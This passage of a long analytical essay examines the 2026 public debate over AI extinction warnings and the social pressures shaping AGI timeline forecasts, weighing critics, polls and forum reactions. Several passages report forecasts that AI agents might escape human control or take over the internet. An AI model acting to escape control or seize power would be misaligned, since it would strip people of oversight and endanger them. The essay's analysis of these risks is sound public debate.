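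He also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. That is a reason not to take Coxon's 100 million views as evidence for his claim, though it is no reason to think he was wrong.

Within about two days, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI, had long expected AI to take off relatively gradually and be made safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. On September 12, Amodei published an essay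 calling for slower development. He worried that within six to twelve months, or by September 2027 at the latest, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

President Trump replied on September 14 with a series of posts, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026). He called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", compared it to climate change, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". When Huang took a call from him on stage at a technology conference the same day, he told the audience that the robots would not be taking over. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) observed that Trump had turned a complicated argument about AI's dangers into another of his personal grievances, alongside the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

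Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". This is hard to reconcile with his adviser Sacks's claim the year before that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from the rules.

### Rapid progress and catastrophe

A forecast like Hubinger's is the chance that AI becomes capable of killing everyone within ten years, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it kills everyone in that time. People who agree on the overall forecast may therefore disagree about both probabilities.

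| Forecaster | Chance of such AI within ten years | Chance of extinction in that time if it arrives | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it soon, moderately worried | 90% | 11% | 10% |
| Unsure when, more worried | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Expects it later, very worried | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Expects it soon, hardly worried | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All of these people except the last could expect to be called doomers, although the last has the shortest timeline. Someone who thinks human-level AI will arrive in 2090 and probably kill everyone would also count as a doomer, despite having a very long timeline.

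People who predict early dates and good results are rarely called doomers. Huang was one of the two executives who said in September 2026 that the world had entered the age of AGI, and the same month he and Trump agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. A week after his posts about the hoax, Trump promised to speed toward "super intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Nobody called either man a doomer for this. Critics accuse optimists of hype instead. People are called doomers for predicting harm, and an early date matters mainly because it makes the harm sound closer.

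Even careful writers confuse forecasts of when AGI will arrive with forecasts of human extinction. The psychologist Steven Pinker opens his essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with the passage from *AI 2027* in which the machines kill nearly everyone. He then cites Scott Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, from one in five to one in three. Pinker concedes that Alexander has given no date for extinction, but adds that *AI 2027* gives 2027, then six weeks away, as the most likely year. That was the most likely year for AGI to arrive. In the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030.

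### Arguments against the forecast

Some of Coxon's critics argued that he was wrong. Two days after the resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, but doesn't think they are trying to take over the world. Even if they were, he writes, someone would have to explain how that leads to everyone's death, and he has never seen anyone do so with "nuance and sophistication". He found the account in a 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares unconvincing, and he thinks people who imagine a war between humans and machines know very little about how wars work.

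Most of this is aimed at the chance of extinction once powerful AI exists. The usual answer is that a person can expect to lose to a chess program without being able to predict its moves. That reasoning works for chess because the program is certainly trying to win and the board is small. An AI trying to kill eight billion people would face many physical obstacles, and Marcus is right to ask how it would overcome them. But the lack of a convincing explanation is a much bigger problem for someone who is sure of extinction than for someone like Hubinger, who puts the chance that it won't happen within the decade at nearly 90%.

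Pinker had been arguing with Alexander since September, when Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), calling such debates a spectator sport. His main argument is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased without limit. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026) quotes and answers this argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

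Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that a later model will be more intelligent still. He thinks progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below human level. He also noted that the models best at translation tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics too, often without special training in each skill. And he reminded Pinker that in 2022 Pinker had guessed that larger models would not overcome GPT-3's simple reasoning failures, and in 2023 had doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

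Alexander has the stronger argument about progress, because models have since done what Pinker doubted they would. Pinker's point about experiments holds up better. OpenAI's agents could settle the Navier–Stokes problem by reasoning alone, but an AI designing a weapon or a drug would have to wait for cells to grow. That might slow a dangerous AI considerably without making it safe.

Alexander and Pinker may agree more than the tone of their letters suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) remarks that both men think AI is dangerous and want it regulated but not banned. Robbins also quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points".

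Julian Togelius, an AI researcher known for his work on games, and five co-authors dispute the predicted date instead. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026), they call the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". They are responding to a paper by Alan Chan and others, including Hinton and Bengio, which predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and that superhuman AI will quickly follow. They object that Chan and his co-authors don't specify what would have to improve. They argue that progress depends on hardware, data, training methods and perhaps discoveries in cognitive science that no one has made, and that any of these could delay it. They also argue that nobody knows how to build AGI, because otherwise somebody would have built it already.

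These are good reasons to doubt the year 2028. But Hattiangadi and colleagues are wrong to conclude, from the claim being "highly uncertain", that any rational estimate of the chance of doom must be "vanishingly slim". If nobody knows what is missing, it could be a lot or very little. They also see no evidence that AI systems are even remotely likely to work out how to reach AGI, but METR's investigation of Anthropic, though its figures are uncertain, is at least some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Their argument concerns AGI in the next few years, so it cannot establish that the risk is tiny over a longer period.

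### The claim that companies profit

Other critics asked less whether Coxon was right than who gained from people believing him. Anthropic was weeks away from a public offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing".

The science writer Philip Ball made a subtler version of the charge in his Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, and that journalists failed to ask where it came from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter said only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand,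 and that they now seem to believe it themselves.

Since Ball allows that the people involved are sincere, proof of their sincerity doesn't refute him. His own account of the history is a bigger problem for his argument. He notes that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom had an AI company, were giving these warnings years ago, so the industry didn't invent the story, though it may have spread it and benefited from it.

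Alexander answered the cruder version in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He cites a 2013 document in which Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei did not work in technology. He also reports the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which the group had been slow to publish. Of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

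The 2013 document is the best of this evidence because it was written before Anthropic existed, so it can't have been meant to promote the company. Alexander overstates his case elsewhere when he says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, a few lines after mentioning that Hinton left Google to speak out. And although Amodei was worried in 2013, Anthropic's marketing department may welcome the attention now.

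Coxon's own finances are mixed evidence. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI. If frightening people raises the value of AI companies, he stood to gain a little, though much less than he gave up by leaving.

Opponents of the industry made the same accusation. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) dismissed the warnings as "criti-hype" and suggested that the public can no longer tell whether a warning signals a real catastrophe or an upcoming share sale. But he also said that an AI helping to make bioweapons or attacking infrastructure would be a serious risk. He seems to object to the round numbers and the word "extinction" more than to the idea that AI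 is dangerous.

### Attacks on Coxon

A third group of critics attacked Coxon personally. Marcus disagreed with him about extinction but defended him against people "apparently on the right" who were trying to destroy his reputation. They had spread false claims about how long he worked at Anthropic, possibly taken from an inaccurate AI-written profile. One widely shared thread portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic Party operative. Someone else called him an entry-level employee, which Marcus considered absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

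Even where they were accurate, these attacks did not address Coxon's main claim, that people in AI companies sincerely fear their own products. He only had to have worked there to know that. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names, and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". Coxon's seniority is more relevant to whether AI will in fact kill everyone. Marcus himself treated him as a good witness to what his colleagues think but a poor authority on that question.

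Not all conservative media treated him as an enemy. The Daily Wire, whose commentary was hostile to what it called AI hysteria, noted that Fox News had also interviewed him. He told Fox's Bret Baier that an arms race would be disastrous and that countries had no choice but to cooperate.

Pinker and Alexander disagreed about where criticism ends and personal attack begins. Alexander accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that people fear AI because they are men, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Pinker apologized for any unintended offense and denied calling Alexander names. He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous", but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That distinction is correct and applies to his use of "preposterous". "Doomer" is harder to defend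 this way because it describes a type of person. Alexander was no gentler, and called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable.

### Claims of a coordinated campaign

Each side has accused the other of running an organized campaign. Sacks has attributed alarm about AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. As Coxon's post spread, Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that the reaction to the post was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, linked to the coming elections and competition from open-source AI.

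Tyler Johnston, an AI safety advocate, made the opposite accusation in the newsletter Model Republic. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he says that much of the abuse of safety advocates came from a network of accounts tied to the industry and the White House. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts through keyword searches and picked out dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

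Johnston links some of the accounts to the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action; to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the industry's political advocacy; and to *All-In*. He also reports that the White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

If these links are right, people with a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation were prominent in the backlash, but that doesn't show that anyone directed it. Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting these attacks, so a chart of their posts was bound to show a lot of attacks. The timing is also weak evidence of coordination, because people acting independently would have started posting about AI safety when it became the biggest story of the week. Johnston says the heavy posters included several with no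 known ties to the industry, such as the "Health Ranger" Mike Adams, and a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

Evidence of coordination would be payments, instructions, or the same unusual wording in many posts. Johnston had looked for shared wording in January. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reported suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to restrict exports of AI chips to China, but these only hinted at coordination. His September article offers weaker evidence, mentioning tabloid stories that "look as if they may have been planted". He concedes that safety groups are well funded and also run campaigns, and that powerful interest groups deserve skepticism. Marcus puts the total funding of doomers at perhaps close to a billion dollars.

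Sacks's theory has the same weakness. Many people expressed alarm at once because they had all read the same post, and a group's wealth doesn't prove that it arranged someone's resignation.

### Whether the label carried a penalty

Lichtenberg says that talk of human extinction from AI used not to be "career-safe" for politicians, though he doesn't name one who suffered for it. By the autumn of 2026 it was safe for some. Cruz and Senator Bernie Sanders, who agree on very little, had both expressed alarm. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal agency that would ban artificial superintelligence. Members of Congress can introduce a bill without the votes to pass it, and this one would have needed the signature of a president who had called the danger a hoax. Its introduction shows that the two sponsors saw little risk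 in being associated with the subject, or thought that they would benefit.

Sam Altman kept his access to the president after he began warning, just before Coxon resigned, that AI was entering a frightening phase. He and Trump met that week on the sidelines of a Republican convention in Dallas, according to an anonymous source quoted by the Associated Press. Christiano, who wrote that "most people could die" if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's post. Hubinger and his colleagues spoke while employed by Anthropic, and there is no report that the company punished them.

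Anthropic had a much worse relationship with the government. The Pentagon tried to label it a security risk, and the administration temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. Trump boasted of having stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. If officials treated Anthropic more harshly because of its warnings, that would be the most severe penalty for a forecast in any of these cases. But both disputes began before September, and a government can have other reasons to quarrel with a company that makes powerful AI. Altman gave similar warnings in September and kept his access, so the warnings alone don't explain how the administration treated Anthropic.

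The threat may have been more serious for smaller organizations. An advocacy group can't count on a meeting with the president, and accusations from the White House could scare off its donors or allies. The groups that spoke to Zeff in 2025 said their accusers were trying to intimidate them, but we can't tell from this whether any of them lost money or fell silent.

### Effects on the public

People heard the warnings despite the backlash. Polling by Blue Rose Research, which Johnston cites, suggested that AI's importance to the public had grown more in a week than over the previous year. A Politico poll found anxiety about AI across party lines, although Trump had tried to make fear of it partisan. These polls measure worry about AI in general, so respondents may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills.

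Critics have also said the warnings do harm. Marcus thinks their net effect over ten years has been to make the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" after each warning. He doesn't show that the warnings caused the investment, and the companies' revenue seems a more likely reason. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon's post left readers anxious and unsure what to do.

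Researchers have tested another common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* in 2025. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

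This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that a person who starts worrying about extinction stops caring about discrimination. The experiments didn't test what happens when the subject fills the news for weeks, as it did after Coxon resigned. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction could still crowd out other problems even if individual readers can worry about both.

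Hoes and Gilardi didn't study the word "doomer", so their results can't show whether it makes people discount a forecast. A similar experiment could test this by giving everyone the same forecast and evidence, but describing the forecast's author to half of them as an AI researcher and to the other half as an AI doomer. Researchers could run it once with a forecast of human-level AI by 2030 and again with a forecast of extinction, to see whether the label also hurts the credibility of people who have only predicted an early date.

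## Pressure toward early dates in AI companies and safety groups

Since before ChatGPT's release, some people in AI companies and safety groups have described a pressure opposite to the one Legg and Altman remember. They say that colleagues expect an early date for AGI, and that anyone who gives a late one has to justify it.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, argued that money and social pressure were distorting forecasts of AGI, especially toward early dates. To show how far this had gone, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

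Taylor's argument starts with funding. Anyone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project looks more valuable if AGI is possible soon. In 2009 Henry Markram, the founder of the Human Brain Project, predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. By Taylor's account, the European Union gave the project €1.3 billion, and many people considered it a failure by 2013. Fear of rivals also raises money. Taylor had heard people say that DeepMind or China would develop AGI soon, and that people who cared about safety therefore had to develop it first.

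The same people said they had to discuss AGI strategy in private to avoid giving rivals ideas. Taylor thought this kept people from examining weak arguments. She described an organization that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build it sooner. A colleague she told about this called it a very good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

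Taylor also thought the field treated its critics badly. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI techniques of the day could not produce general intelligence, and other researchers shunned him. In 2018 Gary Marcus tweeted that Yoshua Bengio now seemed to accept limits of deep learning that Marcus had been pointing out since 2012. Researchers replied that everybody already knew this, that Marcus should offer a solution, or that he should raise his criticisms within the field and not in the press. Taylor objected most to the demand for a solution, because if critics of one route to AGI must propose another, every criticism becomes a new reason to think AGI is near.

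This last part of the argument is the weakest, because some of the people who criticized Marcus did not expect AGI soon either. Zachary Lipton, a professor Taylor had quoted, replied that she had taken him slightly out of context. He was considerably more skeptical about AGI than Marcus, and had criticized Marcus for speaking too optimistically about it. Yann LeCun, another critic she quoted, was telling interviewers that truly intelligent machines were very far off. Taylor answered that she was not accusing these people of promoting early dates, only saying that their rules for criticism helped early dates persist. That is possible, but she had no example of a rule stopping someone from forecasting a late date.

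Secrecy can also bias the public discussion against early AGI. Taylor wrote that she would have published a different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. One reader pointed out that people who find the arguments convincing and dangerous will keep quiet, while people who are not convinced are free to write. Another reader suggested that people publish their probabilities and say how much of their reasoning they are withholding. A third agreed with Taylor about the incentives, but then reported putting a significant probability on early dates and declined to explain why, admitting that this was exactly what Taylor had criticized.

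### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander objected to the words "scam" and "lie", which he thought Taylor was using for honest people who were unknowingly biased in their reasoning. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits, and that hardly any of them had taken their forecasts from industry.

His main objection was that listing the biases on one side proves little when the other side has its own. He compared the essay to an exposé of everything that biases Americans toward the Democratic Party that never asks whether similar things bias them toward the Republicans. Every item could be true, and readers still wouldn't know which party benefited more. Suppose one field has five pressures toward early dates and fifteen toward late ones, and another has the reverse. An honest essayist could list five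 pressures toward early dates in either field, so readers couldn't tell from the list alone which field they were in.

Taylor replied that she could not have written an equally convincing essay about the opposite bias without lying. She added that a court hears each side's case separately, and that finding pressures toward late dates would not remove the ones she had found.

Other readers soon listed pressures toward late dates. One wrote that long timelines were the dominant view in AI, and that researchers who remembered the AI winters thought them more scientific and feared losing funding when the hype collapsed. The same reader linked to statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and the roboticist Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. Another noted that a researcher who says AGI is far off but narrow AI will be profoundly useful gets most of the benefits of sounding important and can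 avoid thinking about the dangers.

Alexander was right that Taylor had not shown which way the whole field leaned. But the two lists mostly describe different people. A professor applying for a grant in 2009 had reasons to avoid discussing AGI, as Legg's friends did, while someone raising money for an AGI company had reasons to say AGI was close. Both pressures could be strong at once, and a person who moved from a university to a start-up might feel each in turn.

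Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Such a survey would be more useful than another list, especially if it separated answers from universities, companies and safety groups.

The ten-year forecast by the executives in the essay runs until 2029, and by late 2026 it no longer looked foolish. Six years after the essay came out, one participant in the discussion wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that it was underrated, "whatever their incentives". Taylor may have been right about their motives, but those motives did not make their forecasts wrong.

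### Ten sources and 200 opinions

A community can also converge on a date when no one has a financial interest in it. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, observed that it had become fashionable in effective altruism to ask people for their timelines and to have an answer ready. He suspected that only a small fraction had worked out their own. If so, people were treating each other's answers as independent when they might all have come from the same ten or so people.

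Suppose two of the ten forecasters are well known and expect AGI in 2030, while the other eight expect it in 2045. Another 200 people have no view of their own, and each repeats one of the ten forecasts. Sixty people repeat each well-known forecaster, and ten repeat each of the others.

| Date | Among the ten sources | Among the 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 (20%) | 120 (60%) |
| 2045 | 8 (80%) | 80 (40%) |
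| Average | 2042 | 2036 |

A newcomer who asks around will find that most people say 2030, although most of those who studied the question say 2045. The newcomer will also be too confident, because 200 answers that came from ten forecasts contain no more information than those ten. If independent forecasts typically miss by ten years, the average of 200 should miss by about eight months, but the average of ten should miss by about three years. So even if equally many people repeated each of the ten forecasts, the average would be four or five times less precise than it appeared.

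Clarke worried that people would keep hearing the same answers and conclude that the community had more or less settled the question. He also expected small groups to converge on similar dates just by talking to each other. He asked people to name their sources. A listener learns much more from "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", for example, than from "median 2040".

Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to name the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The 91 who answered in October 2022 most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, followed by a long tail of others.

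The results partly support Clarke. Apart from the respondents themselves, a few people had most of the influence, including Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, whose arguments were similar enough that Clarke and McCaffary grouped them together. But one commenter saw more variety than they had expected, and more people relying on their own reasoning. It is doubtful that so many did, because people on these forums admire independent views and anyone could take the survey. Another comment suggested reading the results as a record of whom people *claim* to defer to. People listed as minor sources may also have deferred to Cotra, which the survey would have missed.

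Deference doesn't always lead to earlier dates. Cotra, the most popular source in October 2022, had just moved her median to about 2040, so people who followed her would have been pulled toward a much later date than those who followed Kokotajlo. One reader of the results had absorbed both numbers and thought "the vibes have trickled down". This reader would have given the two forecasts less weight if they had been new to them.

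Another comment described "anti-deference," or rejecting a view because of who holds it. If Marcus says that deep learning can't lead to AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people may respond by expecting AGI even sooner. That would be a mistake even if Marcus is wrong, because a bad argument for a late date isn't evidence for an early one.

### Karpathy and the San Francisco dates

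Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Karpathy called this timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with much of what people were predicting at AI parties in San Francisco or on Twitter. But he also wrote that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI".

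Taken literally, Karpathy's remark that ten years was five to ten times too long for the people at these parties means that they expected AGI in one or two years, by the autumn of 2027 at the latest. He was probably speaking loosely, though a few executives did talk this way, including Elon Musk, who had predicted AGI in 2025 or 2026. But Sam Altman gave a later date, 2030, for AI that would surpass anyone in any specialty, and a month later Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, also had a median of 2030 for AGI.

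Karpathy blamed benchmarks and public demonstrations that made AI look more capable than it was, and an industry that was "trying to pretend like this is amazing". He described exaggeration but did not say that people were afraid to give later dates. Giving a later date did him no visible harm. The interview spread widely, and one chief executive wrote that if it didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. But Karpathy was famous and had left OpenAI, so his experience shows little about what a junior employee there could have said to colleagues.

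In October, Karpathy had called AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "slop". Two months later he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He had reversed his view of the agents' usefulness, but his date for AGI may not have changed as much. Willison (2025) pointed out that when Karpathy said agents would take a decade, he meant something like an employee or an intern one could hire. A coding tool can transform programming without being able to do an intern's job well.

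Other evidence from inside the companies is mostly second-hand. In an online exchange in 2025, someone who defended the usefulness of timeline models said that they sometimes gave later dates than "the vibes" from AI companies and Bay Area parties. Another person recalled questioning a document's claim that something about AI was increasing, because the document gave no evidence for it. A leading figure at Anthropic replied that it was increasing "meaningfully" and that the point was too important to lose just because it was hard to measure. Nobody was punished or threatened. The document's writer had no good data beyond the AI Impacts surveys but trusted the Anthropic figure to know the state of the field, so the claim stayed in without a source.

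Coxon described a different pressure, saying that senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI toned down their fears in the press to sound sensible. Both accounts could be true, because the same executive could sound cautious to a journalist and bold at a party. Anyone trying to learn what company staff believe would have to consider which audience they were addressing.

### How dissenters fared

The most direct available test of whether the community punishes people for forecasting late dates is what happened to those who published such forecasts on its own forums.

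In April 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum said that AGI would not exist on January 1, 2030, or even be close. Its reasons included AI's low scores on a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, AI's lack of any clear effect on productivity, and doubts about scaling among respondents to the AAAI survey. It also called people who predicted early AGI an insular subculture, intolerant of criticism, whose members kept "saying increasingly small numbers to each other".

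The post had a score of 46 and 54 comments. Several were sharp. One called its presentation of the puzzle scores "somewhat disingenuous", because the author had added a row of zeros for old models that the source didn't list. Another linked to a video mocking LeCun. But most were about substantive questions, such as whether the puzzles measured general intelligence, and one commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against early dates.

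The most informative reply came from a safety researcher who also doubted that large language models and similar systems would scale to AGI. A couple of months earlier, the researcher had discussed this with a couple of dozen colleagues at an effective altruism conference. Practically all were "intensely interested", to the point that repeating the argument became annoying. Most had counterarguments ready, but a few newcomers to the field had apparently never considered that such models might not lead to AGI.

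The post cited those newcomers as proof of insularity. Another reader replied that the rest of the account described a tolerant group. Both were right, because a group can welcome disagreement and still give newcomers such a one-sided picture that they don't realize its views are disputed.

In October 2025 another post put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, and it drew some ridicule. One commenter imagined the last human on Earth, hunted down by AI, telling it with a dying breath, "you don't really count as AGI". Others argued at length, and one predicted that within two years AI would be settling mathematical problems by combining results from thousands of papers. The author replied that mathematicians were only using the models as a search tool. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, so in this case the critics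 turned out to be closer to the truth than the author.

In 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, made a more careful case for late dates. His median estimate for AI that could do all remote work was about twenty years away. He observed that people in AI often treated one to ten years as a "default position" that others had to argue against, and that even many of his colleagues had much shorter timelines than he did.

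Erdil estimated that remote work is worth about $20 trillion a year in wages worldwide, and that Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage each year. He expected it to take longer, because revenue growth that fast usually slows. He also calculated that if people spent $10 trillion a year on computing in 2045, and prices kept falling at the usual rate, AI would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He gave only a 10% chance that AI would speed up research on itself tenfold within a decade without a large increase in computing.

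Epoch AI published the argument despite these differences. Someone posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it received a score of 50 and nine comments, none of them hostile.

Toby Ord has done even better. In *Broad Timelines*, published in 2026 by the research group Forethought, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were hostile. His 80% range is three to a hundred years. He presented the argument at an effective altruism conference, where one listener found it "annoyingly helpful" for a major life decision. The same forum hosts *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, which gives his reasons for doubting that AI improving itself would cause an explosion of progress. He thinks coding may not be what limits AI research, since researchers also have to choose experiments and invent new designs.

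"Consider chilling out in 2028", a post from mid-2025, got the worst reception. It proposed that if the world still looked much the same in 2028, people on LessWrong should reconsider their focus on doom. It suggested that some of the despair might come from early childhood trauma, and that forecasts of disaster might be a cry for comfort. Some readers liked it, and one described an acquaintance who had wanted to work on AI safety, took on far too much, and had a breakdown. Others were scornful, including one who wrote that the danger of building superintelligence does not depend on whether Hinton or Bengio "were held as a baby". That reply is fair, because the post explained why people hold a belief before showing that the belief is false.

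The most common objection was that 2028 was too early. One reader wrote that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. The post's author replied, "I honestly didn't know that", and had heard almost entirely from people worried about the next few years. The reader agreed that coverage was biased toward very early dates and offered to help anyone who wanted to do for later dates what *AI 2027* had done for early ones. The exchange resembles pluralistic ignorance, because an experienced member of the community had assumed that the most prominent forecasts were typical.

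Even Taylor's essay, which called early dates a scam, was a candidate in a later review of LessWrong's best posts of 2019. One reader said the essay had made it easier to stop treating timelines as central. Another preferred the comments to the essay itself and advised against including it.

Scores and replies are limited evidence because they come from people who chose to read and respond, and anyone put off by the community's attitude may never have posted. Readers also sometimes challenge early dates. One criticized an essay making the case for AGI by 2030, saying that quoting AI company heads about AGI was like quoting tobacco executives about cigarettes.

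Losing a job or funding would be a more serious penalty, but there is little evidence of it. None of these dissenters reports losing a job or a grant for forecasting a late date. Someone with long timelines argued that if funders all accept that AGI will come within ten years, a project that would help in thirty years but not in ten "doesn't get any funding at all", but did not name such a project. The leader of the campaign group PauseAI US described seeing people abandon promising projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which turned out worse. Those people changed their work because of the forecast, without anyone having to punish them.

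### How "long" became short

In 2025 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described how the meanings of "short timelines" and "long timelines" had shifted. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines said there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within ten or twenty years. People with long timelines said there was no sign of it in the next thirty, so preparing for it was a waste of time. Karnofsky's 2016 argument that the chance was above 10% by 2036 ran to 8,500 words. By 2025, people who expected human-level AI in ten or twenty years were considered to have long timelines.

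Some of this shift is only the passage of time. A prediction of 2045 was thirty years away in 2015 and twenty years away in 2025. But the predicted dates also moved earlier. In 2020, "not in the next thirty years" meant after 2050, while in 2025, "ten to twenty years" meant between 2035 and 2045.

The change was also limited to some groups. A reader of Toner's essay reported that two months earlier someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon do their jobs. They laughed, and one said "not in our lifetimes". The reader thought the physicists might be unfamiliar with the latest AI, but also that people in technology might not know how hard physics is.

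Much of the change in dates looks like a response to evidence. After ChatGPT, the forecast in the AI Impacts survey moved thirteen years earlier, which is about as large as the shift in what counted as a "long" timeline. The researchers surveyed mostly worked outside the safety community and had no obvious need to impress people in San Francisco.

Dates in the community have also moved later when progress disappointed people. Wiblin recorded a video explaining why so many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, but opinion was already swinging back by the time he published it. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates earlier in April 2026, they reminded readers that they had promised to update "in both directions". A group that only rewarded early dates would not have drifted later in 2025. However, people who copy one another can also swing together, and a group that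 follows a few forecasters will move with them in either direction.

Conformity seems more likely to explain the gap between what people say in conversation and the probabilities they write down. The safety researcher at the conference noticed that colleagues usually gave a 10% or 20% chance that AGI would need a completely different approach to AI, but mostly talked as if it wouldn't.

People can have a good reason to talk mostly about early dates, though, much like the one Shlegeris gave for Open Philanthropy's spending. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, and that preparing for that case does four times as much good as preparing for a later arrival. Preparing for the early case then has an expected value of 0.25 × 4 = 1, compared with 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for the later case. So this person can reasonably focus on the next three years even though they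 think AGI will probably take longer. Colleagues who hear only about the work may conclude that the person expects AGI within three years, and some may adopt that date.

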